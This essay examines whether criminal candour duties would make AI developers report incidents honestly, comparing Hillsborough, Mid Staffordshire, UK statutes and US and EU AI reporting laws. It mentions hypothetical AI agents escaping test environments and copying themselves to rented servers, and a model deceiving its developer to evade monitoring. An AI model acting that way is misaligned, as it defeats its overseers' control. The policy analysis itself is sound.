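# Would criminal duties of candour make AI developers report incidents honestly?

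## What a duty of candour is, and why AI incident reports raise the question

A duty of candour is a legal obligation to disclose what went wrong, truthfully and without being asked, even when doing so harms the person or organisation disclosing it. English hospitals have had one since 2014. More recently, governments have begun to require AI developers to report some of their failures. This raises the question of whether developers would report more honestly if they risked a criminal conviction for hiding failures or lying about them.

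An AI incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or acted outside the limits its developer or user set, though each law defines it more narrowly. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) lists recent cases including a $25.6 million fraud committed with the help of AI systems and the accidental deletion of all of a company's code. The developer usually knows more about such an event than anyone else, because its servers hold the logs. Its staff decide whether the event counts as an incident and write the report, knowing that a regulator or a court may use it against them.

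Other industries have this problem in a milder form. A crashed aircraft leaves wreckage, and a patient who dies often leaves a family with questions. An AI agent that gets out of its test environment for an hour may leave traces only in the developer's own records. News outlets have recorded more than 10,000 AI safety incidents since 2014, according to Shaffer Shane's *AI incident reporting*, a paper for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, but outsiders mostly see the damage. The public databases that collect such cases from volunteers often lack the information needed to learn from them, as Wei and Heim point out, and the developer holds much of that information.

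### Four duties under one name

People use "candour" for several obligations, and a law can impose one of them without the others.

A duty to notify requires telling a regulator that something has happened, without being asked and usually by a deadline. A developer that finds a customer using its model to work on a biological weapon would have to tell the regulator, even if it had already closed the account and nobody outside the company knew. A law that makes failing to notify a crime creates a failure-to-report offence.

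A duty not to give false information applies only when somebody makes a statement, so a developer that files nothing cannot breach it. Suppose the same developer does file a notice, and writes that its safety filter blocked the customer's requests, when the logs show that the model answered forty of them. That would be a false-information offence, which means giving an authority or the public information that is untrue or misleading.

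A duty to assist an inquiry begins when someone else opens one. Shaffer Shane mentions a Belgian man whom an AI system encouraged to end his life in 2023. If a coroner were investigating a death like that, a developer under this duty would have to hand over the conversations and any internal tests in which its staff had seen the model behave the same way, even if the coroner did not know the tests existed.

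Another duty is to tell the people harmed. If an AI agent deletes a customer's code, the developer owes the customer an explanation, even if it has confidentially notified a regulator. Patients' groups fought for this form of the duty in hospitals. Its scope is limited because a near miss (an event that could have caused harm but did not) has no victim to tell. Even where a patient was involved, the expert group that advised the British government on hospital safety in 2013 did not want staff to tell patients automatically about every error or near miss, according to the law firm Bevan Brittan. Many of the AI events that worry safety researchers have not hurt anyone yet, so their disclosure depends almost entirely on the duty to notify.

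### How a report can deceive

Hillsborough is the standard British example of official dishonesty after a disaster, and it involved both an outright lie and conduct that is harder to classify. On 15 April 1989 a crush at the Sheffield football stadium killed 97 Liverpool supporters. The main cause was a failure of police control. While the disaster was still unfolding, the police commander, David Duckenfield, told football officials that supporters had forced their way into the ground. He later admitted this was a lie. His chief constable corrected it the same evening, but newspapers still printed it the next day.

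In December 2025 the Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC), the watchdog for police in England and Wales, reported that South Yorkshire Police and its lawyers had reviewed every officer's written account before it reached the public inquiry. They amended 327 accounts, about one in four. In 85 of these they changed only spelling, grammar or style. In others they changed "panic" to "extreme urgency", and changed a remark that the radios were not working to say only that the officer's own radio was not working. They also deleted one officer's statement that he could see no senior officer in charge at the end of the ground where people were dying.

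The force edited most subjects inconsistently. For example, it cut or softened criticism of commanders in 63 accounts and left it standing in 49. But it removed all eight mentions of the police watching for overcrowding in the standing pens, and all five mentions of plans or earlier decisions to close the tunnel that led to them. Accepting responsibility for either could have meant admitting that the force had failed on the day.

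Each sentence that remained after the amendments could be true. The IOPC concluded that the officers who ran the process would have had no disciplinary case to answer for the amendments themselves, because the force did not have to volunteer damaging evidence unless someone specifically asked for it, as long as it did not actively mislead. An AI developer could treat an incident report in the same way. For example, it could truthfully write "Our monitoring system flagged the activity" and leave out that nobody read the flag for nine days.

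Silence is simpler, and the best-documented case comes from a hospital. Robert Francis, the barrister who chaired the inquiry into the Mid Staffordshire NHS trust, wrote that hundreds of patients suffered there between 2005 and 2009 while those in charge ignored the warning signs. The chapter *Openness, transparency and candour* in his 2013 report discusses John Moore-Robinson, who died after attending the trust's emergency department. Mr Phair, a senior consultant in that department, wrote a report critical of the care. One of the trust's solicitors asked him to take out the critical paragraphs, and the report never reached the coroner, who had asked for one. The lawyers argued that the opinion was premature because the cause of death was not yet known, that it would distress the family, that the publicity would be bad, and that nobody had complained. A lawyer at an AI company could give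 almost the same reasons. Francis rejected every one as a reason for withholding the report, but he accepted that the lawyers had acted in good faith and were right that nobody had a legal duty to volunteer such material to a coroner.

The parents found out about Phair's report only when they took part in an earlier inquiry into the trust, so this is also a case of late disclosure. A late report can be accurate, and whether it is dishonest depends on why it was late. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a developer delayed a report for two weeks to find the cause of a failure or to close a funding round. Either way, other developers running similar systems go without a warning in the meantime.

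These differences determine which law would apply. A ban on false statements covers Duckenfield's lie. It covers the edited police accounts only if it also bans misleading omissions. Francis wanted this for hospitals. The UK government's *The Care Bill* factsheet reproduces his wording, that their public statements about performance should be "truthful and not misleading by omission". The ban does not cover a report that stays in a solicitor's file.

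### Who is guilty, and of what state of mind

A law can punish the organisation, which pays a fine, or a person inside it, who can go to prison, or both. Francis wanted a crime that individual directors could commit, by misleading a patient or relative about an incident or by dishonestly making "an untruthful statement to a commissioner or regulator", as the health-service magazine HSJ reported. The government's Care Bill factsheet described an offence for healthcare providers, meaning primarily the organisations. The choice matters a good deal in a large AI company because the engineer who read the logs, the lawyer who cut a paragraph and the executive who signed the form may be different people, and quite possibly none of them both knew the truth and wrote the falsehood.

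Most serious crimes also have a mental element, a state of mind that the prosecutor must prove. An executive who strikes out a line so that the regulator will not see it acts with intent. One who signs the form knowing that nobody has checked the logs, and that the figures may well be wrong, is reckless. Under strict liability, the company is guilty if the figure is wrong, and the prosecutor need not prove intent, recklessness or even carelessness. Legislators often soften this with a due diligence defence, which lets an organisation escape conviction by proving that it took all reasonable steps to avoid the breach.

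Neither end of this range suits incident reports well. Intent is hard to prove against people who edit with a lawyer's advice and can give a respectable reason for each cut. Strict liability is much easier to prove, but nobody knows much in the first day after an incident, and a developer that would commit a crime by getting the early facts wrong has a good reason to write as little as possible or to wait. This objection to strict liability is weaker when the offence is failing to report, because it is easy to check whether a notice arrived by the deadline. Even then, someone has to decide when the company "knew" that it had an incident.

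### From hospital wards to AI developers

The idea predates Francis. His lecture slides (Francis, 2013) list a statement by a committee of MPs in 2000 that doctors should tell relatives the facts, a call for a duty of candour from the Bristol Royal Infirmary inquiry in 2001, and a proposal from the government's chief medical officer in 2003. The 2003 proposal would have exempted staff from disciplinary action if they reported, so the idea that candour might need protection as well as compulsion dates back at least that far.

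Francis's scheme had some of both. Providers and their clinical staff would have to disclose when they believed or suspected that treatment had caused death or serious injury. Disclosure would not in itself count as an admission of civil or criminal liability, as HSJ explained. Ministers eventually agreed to a statutory duty on healthcare organisations. Progress was slower for the police and the rest of the state. Andy Burnham, now prime minister, introduced a "Hillsborough Law" in 2017, but it lapsed at that year's election (Full Fact, *Is the government on track to introduce a ‘Hillsborough Law’?*, 2026). Its successor was still before the House of Lords in late November (UK Parliament, *Public Office (Accountability) Bill*, 2026).

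Calls for AI incident reporting developed mostly separately from the hospital and police campaigns for candour, and took aviation and medicine as their models. Shaffer Shane did not want the British government to keep learning about new kinds of harm from the news. His three immediate recommendations were a system for the government to report failures in its own use of AI, a consultation to find the worst gaps, and staff who could investigate. He did not include a penalty for reporting badly. Wei and Heim studied the reporting systems of nine American industries, from nuclear power to pesticides, and treated the choice between voluntary and mandatory reporting as one of seven design decisions. The hospital and police campaigners were responding to a different problem. They already had inquiries and coroners to collect evidence, but had watched institutions edit the evidence they submitted.

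### What would count as success

"Would it work?" is too loose a question to test, because a criminal penalty could do three separate things.

A duty of candour could produce more reports. The aim is to reduce underreporting, the gap between the incidents that happen and those that reach a reporting system. Because the number of reports also rises when incidents do, measuring that gap requires an independent estimate of the total number of incidents. For American aviation, Wei and Heim cite a study which estimated that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reach the regulator's systems. There does not seem to be a comparable figure for AI incidents, and it is hard to see where one would come from while the developers hold the logs.

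A duty of candour could make reports more truthful. Testing this requires comparing the reports with the underlying records, as the IOPC did when it checked what officers first wrote against what the force submitted. The number of reports and their truthfulness can move in opposite directions. A developer afraid of being prosecuted for silence might report everything, but in notices from which its lawyers have removed the substance.

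Or it could produce more learning, meaning that somebody finds the cause and changes something. At Mid Staffordshire, learning failed along with disclosure. Nobody at the trust checked whether Phair was right or reviewed how the department trained and supervised its junior doctors. But even a full and honest report can go unread, and there is some reason to think that punishment and learning interfere with each other, since people will not volunteer their mistakes to an agency that fines them for doing so. Wei and Heim found that systems built for both are rare because the two goals tend to call for opposite designs.

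Supporters of criminal penalties expect more reports and truer ones, and their strongest example is the Mid Staffordshire lawyers. NHS policy already encouraged openness, but the lawyers withheld the report because disclosure looked likely to harm their client and silence was lawful. As long as both are true, a cautious lawyer will advise silence. If silence were a crime, the same caution would lead the lawyer to advise disclosure. The IOPC's *Hillsborough investigation* page attributes the lack of disciplinary cases to the same gap, because police standards in 1989 contained no specific duty of candour and the force could therefore present its "best case". The IOPC thinks the proposed duty, backed by criminal sanctions, might have brought the facts out far sooner. In AvMA's *Government Response to Francis disappointing but U turn on Duty of Candour* (2015), Peter Walsh, who ran a charity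 for injured patients, expected a legal duty to "help change the culture of cover up and denial", though he added that it would take a lot of hard work. An AI developer has at least as much to lose by disclosing as a hospital does. Reporting can lead to fines, lawsuits, delayed products and lost reputation, and supporters doubt that good intentions will outweigh these risks.

Sceptics expect fear of prosecution to do more harm than good. Donald Berwick, an American expert on patient safety, led the National Advisory Group, which advised the government after the Francis report. In *A promise to learn*, the group accepted that rules and enforcement have their place but wrote that they "pale in potential compared to the power of pervasive and constant learning". Most failures begin as honest mistakes by people who could keep quiet, and an organisation that worries about prosecution may teach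 them to do so. David Dalton and Norman Williams, in their review of candour, thought reputation one of the strongest influences on how organisations behave, and wanted to keep candid explanations from becoming evidence of negligence. In *When Things Go Wrong*, a report on inquests and inquiries by the law-reform charity JUSTICE, some members of the working party thought criminal sanctions essential to make a candour duty effective. Others were unconvinced, but they agreed that the duty should respect the privilege against self-incrimination, which lets people refuse to supply evidence of their own crimes. Berwick's group wanted criminal sanctions to be extremely rare and never to apply to unintended errors, but it also recommended a new offence for healthcare organisations that withhold or obstruct relevant information, as the UK government noted when it published the review. A sceptic can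 therefore accept a penalty for deliberate concealment and still doubt that a nurse or an engineer, deciding whether to mention a mistake, will trust prosecutors to leave honest mistakes alone.

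## How a criminal candour offence is built

Whether engineers can trust prosecutors not to pursue honest mistakes depends a good deal on how Parliament words the offence. Three British laws already make it a crime for organisations to withhold or misstate certain facts about themselves. Regulation 20, in force since 2014, requires English healthcare providers to tell patients about serious incidents. Section 92 of the Care Act 2014 makes it an offence for care providers to supply false or misleading data, and the Online Safety Act 2023 creates information offences that apply to technology firms. The Public Office (Accountability) Bill, known as the "Hillsborough Law" and still before the House of Lords, would add a duty of candour towards inquiries and inquests.

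| | Regulation 20 | Care Act, section 92 | Online Safety Act information offences | Public Office (Accountability) Bill, clause 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who must comply** | Registered health and social care providers and their registered managers | NHS trusts and other care providers listed in regulations | Online services, and others holding information that the regulator needs | Public authorities and officials, some contractors, and bodies with health and safety duties |
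| **Trigger** | The provider learns of a serious safety incident | A law requires the provider to supply or publish certain data | The regulator, Ofcom, sends an information notice | An inquiry, inquest or specified investigation exists |
| **What to disclose** | All the facts the provider knows, to the patient or family | The required data, with nothing materially false or misleading | Whatever the notice demands | Relevant information, with the most significant items pointed out |
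| **Mental element** | None | None | None for not answering; knowledge or recklessness for a false answer | Intent to impede; for most obligations, recklessness is enough |
| **Defence** | Due diligence | Due diligence | For not answering: it was not reasonably practicable to comply | None in the clause, but the duty extends only to reasonable assistance |
| **Maximum penalty** | £2,500 fine | Two years in prison, a fine, or both | Two years in prison for a knowingly false answer | Two years in prison, a fine, or both |
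| **Managers** | Liable for consent, connivance or neglect | Liable for consent, connivance or neglect | A named senior manager is liable for not taking all reasonable steps | Liable for consent or connivance; the chief executive has a separate duty |

### The three laws already in force

Regulation 20 is the only one of the four in which the incident itself triggers the duty. A provider must tell the patient or the family in person, as soon as reasonably practicable, once it knows that something unintended has happened in the patient's care and seems to have caused, or could still cause, death or significant harm. The provider must explain what it knows, say what further enquiries it will make, apologise, and follow up in writing. Failing to notify is a crime, and so is leaving the required contents out of a notification.

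Strict liability for early reports would normally encourage people to write as little as possible. Regulation 20 avoids this by requiring an account that is true "to the best of" the provider's knowledge and covers the facts known on the day. A hospital that gets the cause wrong on Monday and corrects it on Friday has done nothing illegal. A rule for AI developers could use almost the same wording, though accounts of near misses would have to go to a regulator.

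Section 92 applies to information that a care provider is already legally required to supply and that regulations specify. The provider is guilty if the information is false or misleading in a material respect, even if everyone there believed it was accurate. Its only defence is to prove that it took all reasonable steps and exercised all due diligence.

Suppose a similar law covered AI developers, and one of them had to publish its number of serious incidents each quarter. It publishes 12 when its logs contain 19, because the script that counted them missed a category. Nobody lied, so a prosecution for an offence that required intent would fail. Under a version of section 92, the developer would have to show that it had checked the script properly, which gives it a reason to do so before publishing. The prosecutor would not need to find one person who both knew the true figure and wrote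 the false one. But the offence would not apply to a developer that had no duty to publish the figure.

Under the Online Safety Act, Ofcom, the communications regulator, can send a company a notice demanding information. It is a crime not to comply, to give an answer while knowing or not caring that it is false, or to destroy or alter the information so that Ofcom will not get it. Ofcom can also make the company name a senior manager who will be responsible for the answer. If the company then commits one of these offences, the manager also commits an offence if they failed to take all reasonable steps to prevent it. This solves the problem of responsibility being spread across many people, because the company has to pick the responsible person before anything goes wrong with the answer.

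These offences already apply to some AI developers. Ofcom told companies in 2024 that the Act covers certain chatbots, including ones that search the web or let users share the chatbot's output with each other. But such a company can do a lot wrong without committing an information offence, as long as Ofcom doesn't know what to ask.

### The Hillsborough Law, clause by clause

The Bill's criminal penalties apply to a much narrower duty than the one in its purpose clause. Under the purpose clause, public authorities and officials should "at all times perform their functions" with candour, transparency and frankness. In the text that the Commons sent to the Lords in July 2026, which UK Parliament published, clause 2 applies that standard to "dealings with inquiries and investigations". The definitions limit these to public inquiries, certain local authority inquiries, coroners' investigations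 and their Scottish and Northern Irish equivalents, so nobody can breach the duty until one of these exists.

When there is an inquiry, an authority or official must notify whoever is leading it if they have grounds to believe that they hold relevant information or that their own acts may be relevant. They must do this as soon as reasonably practicable after learning of the inquiry. The fuller obligations begin when the person leading the inquiry issues a direction. The authority must then hand over relevant information, point out anything likely to be particularly significant, correct earlier errors and omissions, and provide a position statement. It must do all this quickly and "without favour to their own, or another person's, position".

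Several of these obligations seem to respond to what went wrong at Hillsborough and Mid Staffordshire. South Yorkshire Police could defend its edited accounts in part because it had no duty to volunteer damaging evidence. Under clause 2, it would have had to supply that evidence and draw attention to it. An organisation that buried the one important document among 40,000 others would also risk breaking the law.

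For a conviction under clause 5, the prosecutor must prove a state of mind as well as a breach, and the test varies with the obligation. If an official withholds information after a direction, recklessness about whether this will impede the inquiry is enough. If the official never comes forward, the prosecutor must prove an intention to impede. So the mental test is strictest for the obligation closest to volunteering information. This has some justification, because people have to guess what an inquiry might want before a direction arrives. But officials can easily say they didn't think the information was relevant, and that is hard to disprove.

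The maximum sentence is two years. The Ministry of Justice and Cabinet Office's *Public Office (Accountability) Bill European Convention on Human Rights Memorandum* defends this on the ground that it mirrors the penalties for existing offences of failing to produce evidence to inquiries and coroners. Company officers are liable if they consented to or connived in the offence. Neglect is not enough, although it is under the healthcare laws. But clause 2 separately requires the person in charge of an authority to take all reasonable steps to secure compliance, and a chief executive who recklessly fails to do so can be convicted personally. The Crown cannot be convicted, so a government department cannot be prosecuted, though its officials can.

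Clause 12 creates a different offence, misleading the public, which needs no inquiry. The prosecutor must prove that an authority or official intended to mislead the public or was reckless about it, and knew or ought to have known that the act was seriously improper. The act must also have

- involved significant or repeated dishonesty on a matter of significant public concern,
- caused or contributed to harm, or had the potential to, and
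- departed significantly from the proper exercise of the person's functions.

A reasonable person would also have to find it seriously improper. Dishonesty includes "concealment" and "obfuscation", and elsewhere the Bill defines an act to include an omission, so a true but carefully incomplete press statement could count. Reasonable excuse is a defence, which the prosecution must disprove once there is enough evidence to raise it. Separate protections cover journalism, the intelligence services and armed forces on active service. The Ministry of Justice and Cabinet Office accept that the threshold is high, and write that an official who "slightly exaggerates or inadvertently gives a misleading impression" would not reach it.

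### A developer that supplies a hospital

Most AI developers are private companies, and the Bill is mainly about the state. But clause 4 extends the duty towards inquiries to a private person or company that had a "relevant public responsibility" in connection with an incident. A company had such a responsibility if health and safety law made it responsible towards the members of the public affected, or if it was providing a service to a public authority, under a direct contract, through activities that had a significant impact on the public. The law firm Keoghs warned in *Public Office (Accountability) Bill moves through Parliament* (2026) that the Bill would have implications for organisations that deal with public bodies.

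Suppose a developer sells a public hospital a system that ranks emergency patients by urgency. After an update, the system ranks some patients with sepsis too low, and three of them die. The developer's engineers had logged the fault nineteen days before the first death.

At first the Bill requires nothing of the developer. The hospital must speak to the families under Regulation 20, but it may not know about the engineers' log. If the software counts as a medical device, its maker must report serious incidents to the medicines regulator under separate rules. Once a coroner opens an investigation into the deaths, clause 4 applies, because the developer has a direct contract with a public authority and its service plainly affected the public. The developer must then tell the coroner that it has relevant information. Once the coroner issues a direction, the developer must produce the log and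 point out why it matters.

If the company's lawyer instead drafts a statement that the system "performed within its published accuracy range", which is true on average, and leaves out the log, the company has breached clause 2. To convict it, a prosecutor would have to show that whoever was responsible at least saw the risk of impeding the coroner and unreasonably took it. The lawyer's emails might well prove that, if the prosecutor could get them. The chief executive may also be personally liable, though this is less clear. Clause 4 treats the company as a public authority, but it treats an individual as a public official only if they had a relevant public responsibility. A defence lawyer would argue that the chief executive had none.

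The same company could put the same sentence in a press release without committing the clause 12 offence, unless it counts as a public authority in its own right. The only duty that clause 4 extends to suppliers is the duty towards inquiries.

Whether the offences cover a developer can depend on who holds the contract and on where the developer was formed and acted. Hospitals often buy a records system from one firm, which in turn pays an AI developer for access to its model. The records firm then has the direct contract with the hospital, even though the developer has the logs. The Ministry of Justice and Cabinet Office explain that the offences cover overseas conduct by British nationals, people habitually resident in the UK and bodies formed under UK law. A developer incorporated in Delaware, whose staff decided in San Francisco to withhold the log, is none of these. The prosecutor would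 have to argue that the failure to inform a British coroner happened in Britain.

Now suppose people use the same model at home, through a phone app, and three die after it advises them to wait until morning. A coroner may still investigate, but the developer has no contract with a public authority, so it is bound only if it had a responsibility to those users under health and safety law. The families' lawyers could argue that it did, because the Health and Safety at Work Act requires employers to protect people outside their workforce from the risks of their business, and the Bill defines health and safety legislation broadly. That argument would be weak for a chatbot run from abroad. If it failed, the coroner could still demand specific evidence, and existing law makes it an offence to withhold it. But like South Yorkshire Police in 1989, the developer would only have to answer questions,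 and would have no duty to suggest what else to ask.

Finally, suppose nobody is using the product yet, and during an internal test an AI agent escapes its test environment, copies itself to a rented server and runs there for six hours before staff notice and shut it down. The Bill requires nothing in this case, because there is no death for a coroner to investigate and a minister would have to hear about the escape before setting up an inquiry.

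Ministers could narrow part of this gap. The Bill lets them extend the duty to other kinds of investigation by regulations, and the Labour MP Valerie Vaz lists police misconduct, healthcare, health and safety and ombudsman investigations among the planned extensions (Vaz (2026), in *Public Office (Accountability) Bill (Remaining Stages)*). An investigation by an AI regulator could in principle be added. But someone would still have to open it, and Hillsborough shows the risk of relying on that. David Alton was then the MP of a man who later became the 97th victim. Alton (2026), in *The Hillsborough Bill*, told the Lords that he had asked the chairman of the Police Complaints Authority for an independent inquiry, and that the chairman assured the chief constable he had done his best to "deflect" the complaint. American and European laws that require AI developers to report incidents avoid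 this weakness because the incident itself triggers the duty.

### The right not to incriminate oneself

In England the privilege against self-incrimination generally covers any answer that would tend to expose a person to prosecution, and the right to a fair trial under the European Convention on Human Rights includes a version of it. A criminal duty of candour conflicts with this privilege because the state would be threatening people with prison for withholding evidence that could be used to convict them.

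The Bill resolves this conflict in favour of the privilege. For public inquiries, it applies a rule from the Inquiries Act 2005 that nobody has to produce evidence a civil court could not make them produce. For inquests, it uses the equivalent rule in the coroners' legislation. According to the Ministry of Justice and Cabinet Office, any regulations that extend the duty to other investigations must also protect the privilege.

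English law lets companies as well as people claim the privilege against self-incrimination. In the hospital example, the three deaths could lead to the developer being prosecuted for corporate manslaughter or a health and safety offence. The developer could therefore decline to explain why it shipped the update after its engineers had logged the fault. The log itself is probably harder to withhold, because English courts have moved towards denying the privilege for documents that existed before anyone demanded them, though the law is not completely settled. The engineer who wrote the log could also refuse to answer questions if she feared being prosecuted herself.

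The privilege against self-incrimination makes compelled candour weakest where the conduct was worst. A developer that may have committed manslaughter can withhold part of its account, while one that made an innocent mistake must disclose everything. The privilege protects only silence, so a developer that relies on it still can't lie.

The civil-court rule also protects confidential legal advice. If a company's lawyers run the investigation after an incident, the company may be able to withhold what they wrote, which gives it a strong reason to put them in charge.

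To get the missing answers, the Attorney General can promise witnesses that prosecutors will not use their own evidence against them. Witnesses at the inquiry into the Grenfell Tower fire, which killed 72 people in London in 2017, received this promise for their oral evidence. The promise makes a full account more likely but makes it harder to convict, and bereaved families may want both a full account and a conviction.

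In the United States, the Fifth Amendment protects people from having to incriminate themselves, but in *Hale v. Henkel* (1906) the Supreme Court refused to extend that protection to corporations. In *Braswell v. United States* (1988) the Court went further and held that a man who ran his own small companies could not refuse to hand over their records, even if doing so might incriminate him. The prosecution could use what the records contained but could not tell the jury that he had produced them. An American engineer can still refuse to testify about her own conduct. A US law could therefore require an AI company to hand over records of its own crimes, and the company could not object on the ground of self-incrimination, whereas a British company might at least try.

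### Progress and criticism in Parliament

MPs approved the Bill on 14 July 2026, but it is not yet law. Some headlines announced its passage, including the Morning Star's *Why the Hillsborough Law has finally been passed, 37 years on* (2026), although the Lords still had to approve it. In the Associated Press report *British lawmakers approve Hillsborough Law to stop official cover-ups after tragedies*, Lawless (2026) expected this "in the coming weeks". The Lords held their second-reading debate on 1 September, and on 26 November UK Parliament still listed it as a bill. The current text was then a Lords version dated 21 October, so the clause numbers and details of the July version may change. Even after the Bill becomes law, most of it will take effect only on dates that ministers choose.

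The Bill had also moved slowly before that. The Ministry of Justice's *Public Office (Accountability) Bill Explanatory Notes* (2026) record that it finished its Commons committee stage in the previous parliamentary session and that MPs voted in April 2026 to carry it over. The main dispute was about whether it should cover the intelligence services. Lawless reported that the government gave way to bereaved families and agreed to include the services, with a secure process for sensitive material. Under clause 6, an intelligence officer gives protected information to the head of the service, who must pass it to the inquiry unless someone applies for restrictions or asks for a different kind of inquiry.

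Peers have mostly objected to gaps in the Bill's coverage. Baroness Jones of Moulsecoomb, a Green peer, asked in February why the offence of misleading the public, then clause 11, left out MPs and members of the Lords (Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 26th February 2026* (2026)). Part of the answer is that the Bill of Rights of 1689 stops courts from questioning what members say in Parliament. The government also notes in its memorandum that European human rights judges give special weight to the free speech of elected representatives. Neither point explains very well why an unelected peer should be free to mislead the public in a television interview.

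The charity JUSTICE thought the same offence was too hard to prove, and in *The Public Office (Accountability) Bill* it asked Parliament to drop the need to prove actual harm. The July text meets this objection because potential harm is enough. If anyone adapted the offence for AI developers, it could therefore cover lies about near misses.

Alton, now a peer and the chair of Parliament's human rights committee, supported the Bill but wanted it to go further. A bereaved Hillsborough family had hoped for one enforceable code of conduct for all public officials, but the Bill requires each authority to adopt its own code and set out the disciplinary consequences of breaking it. Alton also asked how the government would give families legal representation to match the state's. The Bill already partly addresses this by providing legal aid without a means test for bereaved relatives at inquests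 where a public authority is involved. He asked for a stronger role for the Independent Public Advocate, who helps victims after major disasters, and the minister replied that the Bill might be broad enough to include it.

Alton's question about universities comes closest to the problem of AI companies. Universities are independent institutions that also exercise public functions, and he asked the minister to write to him about whether the duty would fully apply to them at an inquest into a student's death. Baroness Jones tabled amendments that would define a "higher education provider" and change the Bill's list of public bodies (UK Parliament's *Committee stage Amendments on Public Office (Accountability) Bill*). If Parliament has to name universities to be sure of covering them, it would almost certainly have to name AI developers too.

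## What AI developers must report now, and the penalties for not doing so

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws that require AI developers to report some incidents without being asked. The penalties are civil or administrative, so a developer that breaks these laws risks a fine, but its executives do not risk prison. Lying in a report may still be a crime under older, more general laws. But the definitions of a reportable incident are narrow, and a developer that does not report an event outside them has usually done nothing illegal.

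| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU AI Act, Article 55 | EU AI Act, Article 73 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Applies from** | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | August 2025; fines from August 2026 | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| **Who reports** | Developers of the largest models | The same, if the model has a link to New York | Providers of models with "systemic risk" | Providers of high-risk AI systems |
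| **To whom** | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | The national market regulator |
| **Trigger** | A "critical safety incident" | The same | A "serious incident" | A "serious incident" |
| **Deadline** | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the voluntary code | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for the gravest disruption |
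| **Near misses** | Only some cases of a model deceiving its developer | The same | Mostly no | No |
| **Internal use** | Yes | Yes | Doubtful before release | No |
| **False statements** | Civil ban, with a good-faith exception | The same | Fines for misleading answers to official requests | The same |
| **Maximum penalty** | $1 million per violation (civil) | $1 million, then $3 million (civil) | 3% of world turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (administrative) | Set partly by each country; 1% or €7.5 million for misleading answers (administrative) |

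### The American state laws

California's law set the pattern. The copy in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), part of an archive of AI legislation, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. Any company that has trained such a model, or started to, must report a "critical safety incident", which means any of the following:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work), changes them or steals them, and a person dies or suffers injury as a result.
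- Harm results "from the materialization of a catastrophic risk".
- The developer loses control of the model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- The model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will help to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The risk counts only if the model would do this by giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime with no meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

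Two of the four categories therefore require a death or an injury, and the second category, on its most natural reading, requires harm on a catastrophic scale. Only deception by the model is reportable before anyone has been harmed. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, cite a comparison by Gomez and colleagues that found no duty to report near misses in either SB 53 or the EU Act. That seems right in general, but the deception category is an exception, and it covers something safety researchers worry about a good deal.

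The report can be very short. California's form must cover the date, the reasons the event qualifies, whether it involved internal use of the model, and "a short and plain statement" of what happened. The law does not require the cause, the logs or the names of anyone harmed. A developer that learns more later "may" file an amended report, so it has no express duty to correct an inaccurate first report. The Hillsborough Bill would be stricter, requiring authorities to correct earlier errors and omissions once an inquiry has issued a direction.

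SB 53 bars a frontier developer from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. The only exception is for statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable, so intent does not have to be proved, as it usually does in a prosecution. A developer whose staff sincerely believed a careless figure could still be liable. The ban probably also covers some half-truths, such as reporting that the monitoring system raised a flag but omitting that nobody read it for nine days. It may not cover everything in an incident report, because the statement has to concern catastrophic risk. If someone steals a model's weights and one person is injured, the developer must report it, but could argue that a false detail about the injury was not a statement about catastrophic risk.

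The Act's civil penalties apply only to a "large frontier developer", one whose group had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Such a developer can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation for failing to report or for making a banned statement, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. These penalties are small for the companies involved, since a company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes. A start-up with a frontier model and little revenue has the same duty to report incidents, but the Act sets no civil penalty for ignoring it.

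New York's law uses the same four categories as California's and nearly the same ban on false statements. The main difference is the deadline. California's 15 days run from "discovering" the incident, which leaves room to argue about when an investigation became a discovery. New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives a developer 72 hours from deciding that an incident has occurred, or from learning enough to reasonably believe that one has, so a company can't extend the deadline by putting off its decision.

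New York first passed a much broader law. According to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, it covered events suggesting that a model could cause critical harm as well as events that had caused it. Its examples included a model acting autonomously without a user's request and unauthorised access to the weights, neither of which had to injure anyone. Counsel Stack's *Violations* (2026) preserves the original penalty section, which allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and up to $30 million for later ones. The governor signed the replacement on 27 March 2026, and the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes it as bringing several key definitions into line with California's. The replacement lowered the fines and reduced the number of near misses a developer must report, and the second change may well matter more for honest reporting.

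The new office in New York can partly reverse this without going back to the legislature, because the Act lets it consider additional reporting requirements. On 17 November 2026 the state's attorney general announced a dedicated AI unit to enforce the Act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Developers also face a separate penalty of $1,000 a day for not correcting false information in their registration, but this information concerns matters such as who owns the company and where its offices are.

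In July 2026, the governor of Illinois signed a law modelled on the other two, the Daily Herald reported. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version the state senate passed before the final text, has the same four triggers and a 72-hour deadline. It would also require annual outside audits of large developers from 2028. The auditor would check whether the developer follows its own safety framework, including its procedures for identifying incidents, and would have access to the necessary records. The maximum fines are the same as New York's, and Hoodline's *Illinois Puts Big AI on the Hot Seat* (2026) notes that only the attorney general can seek them.

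All three laws exempt the reports from public-records requests. Developers therefore risk less by reporting, since rivals and plaintiffs' lawyers can't use such requests to get a copy. But the outsiders most likely to notice a false report, such as a customer whose systems an AI agent damaged, will not normally see it either.

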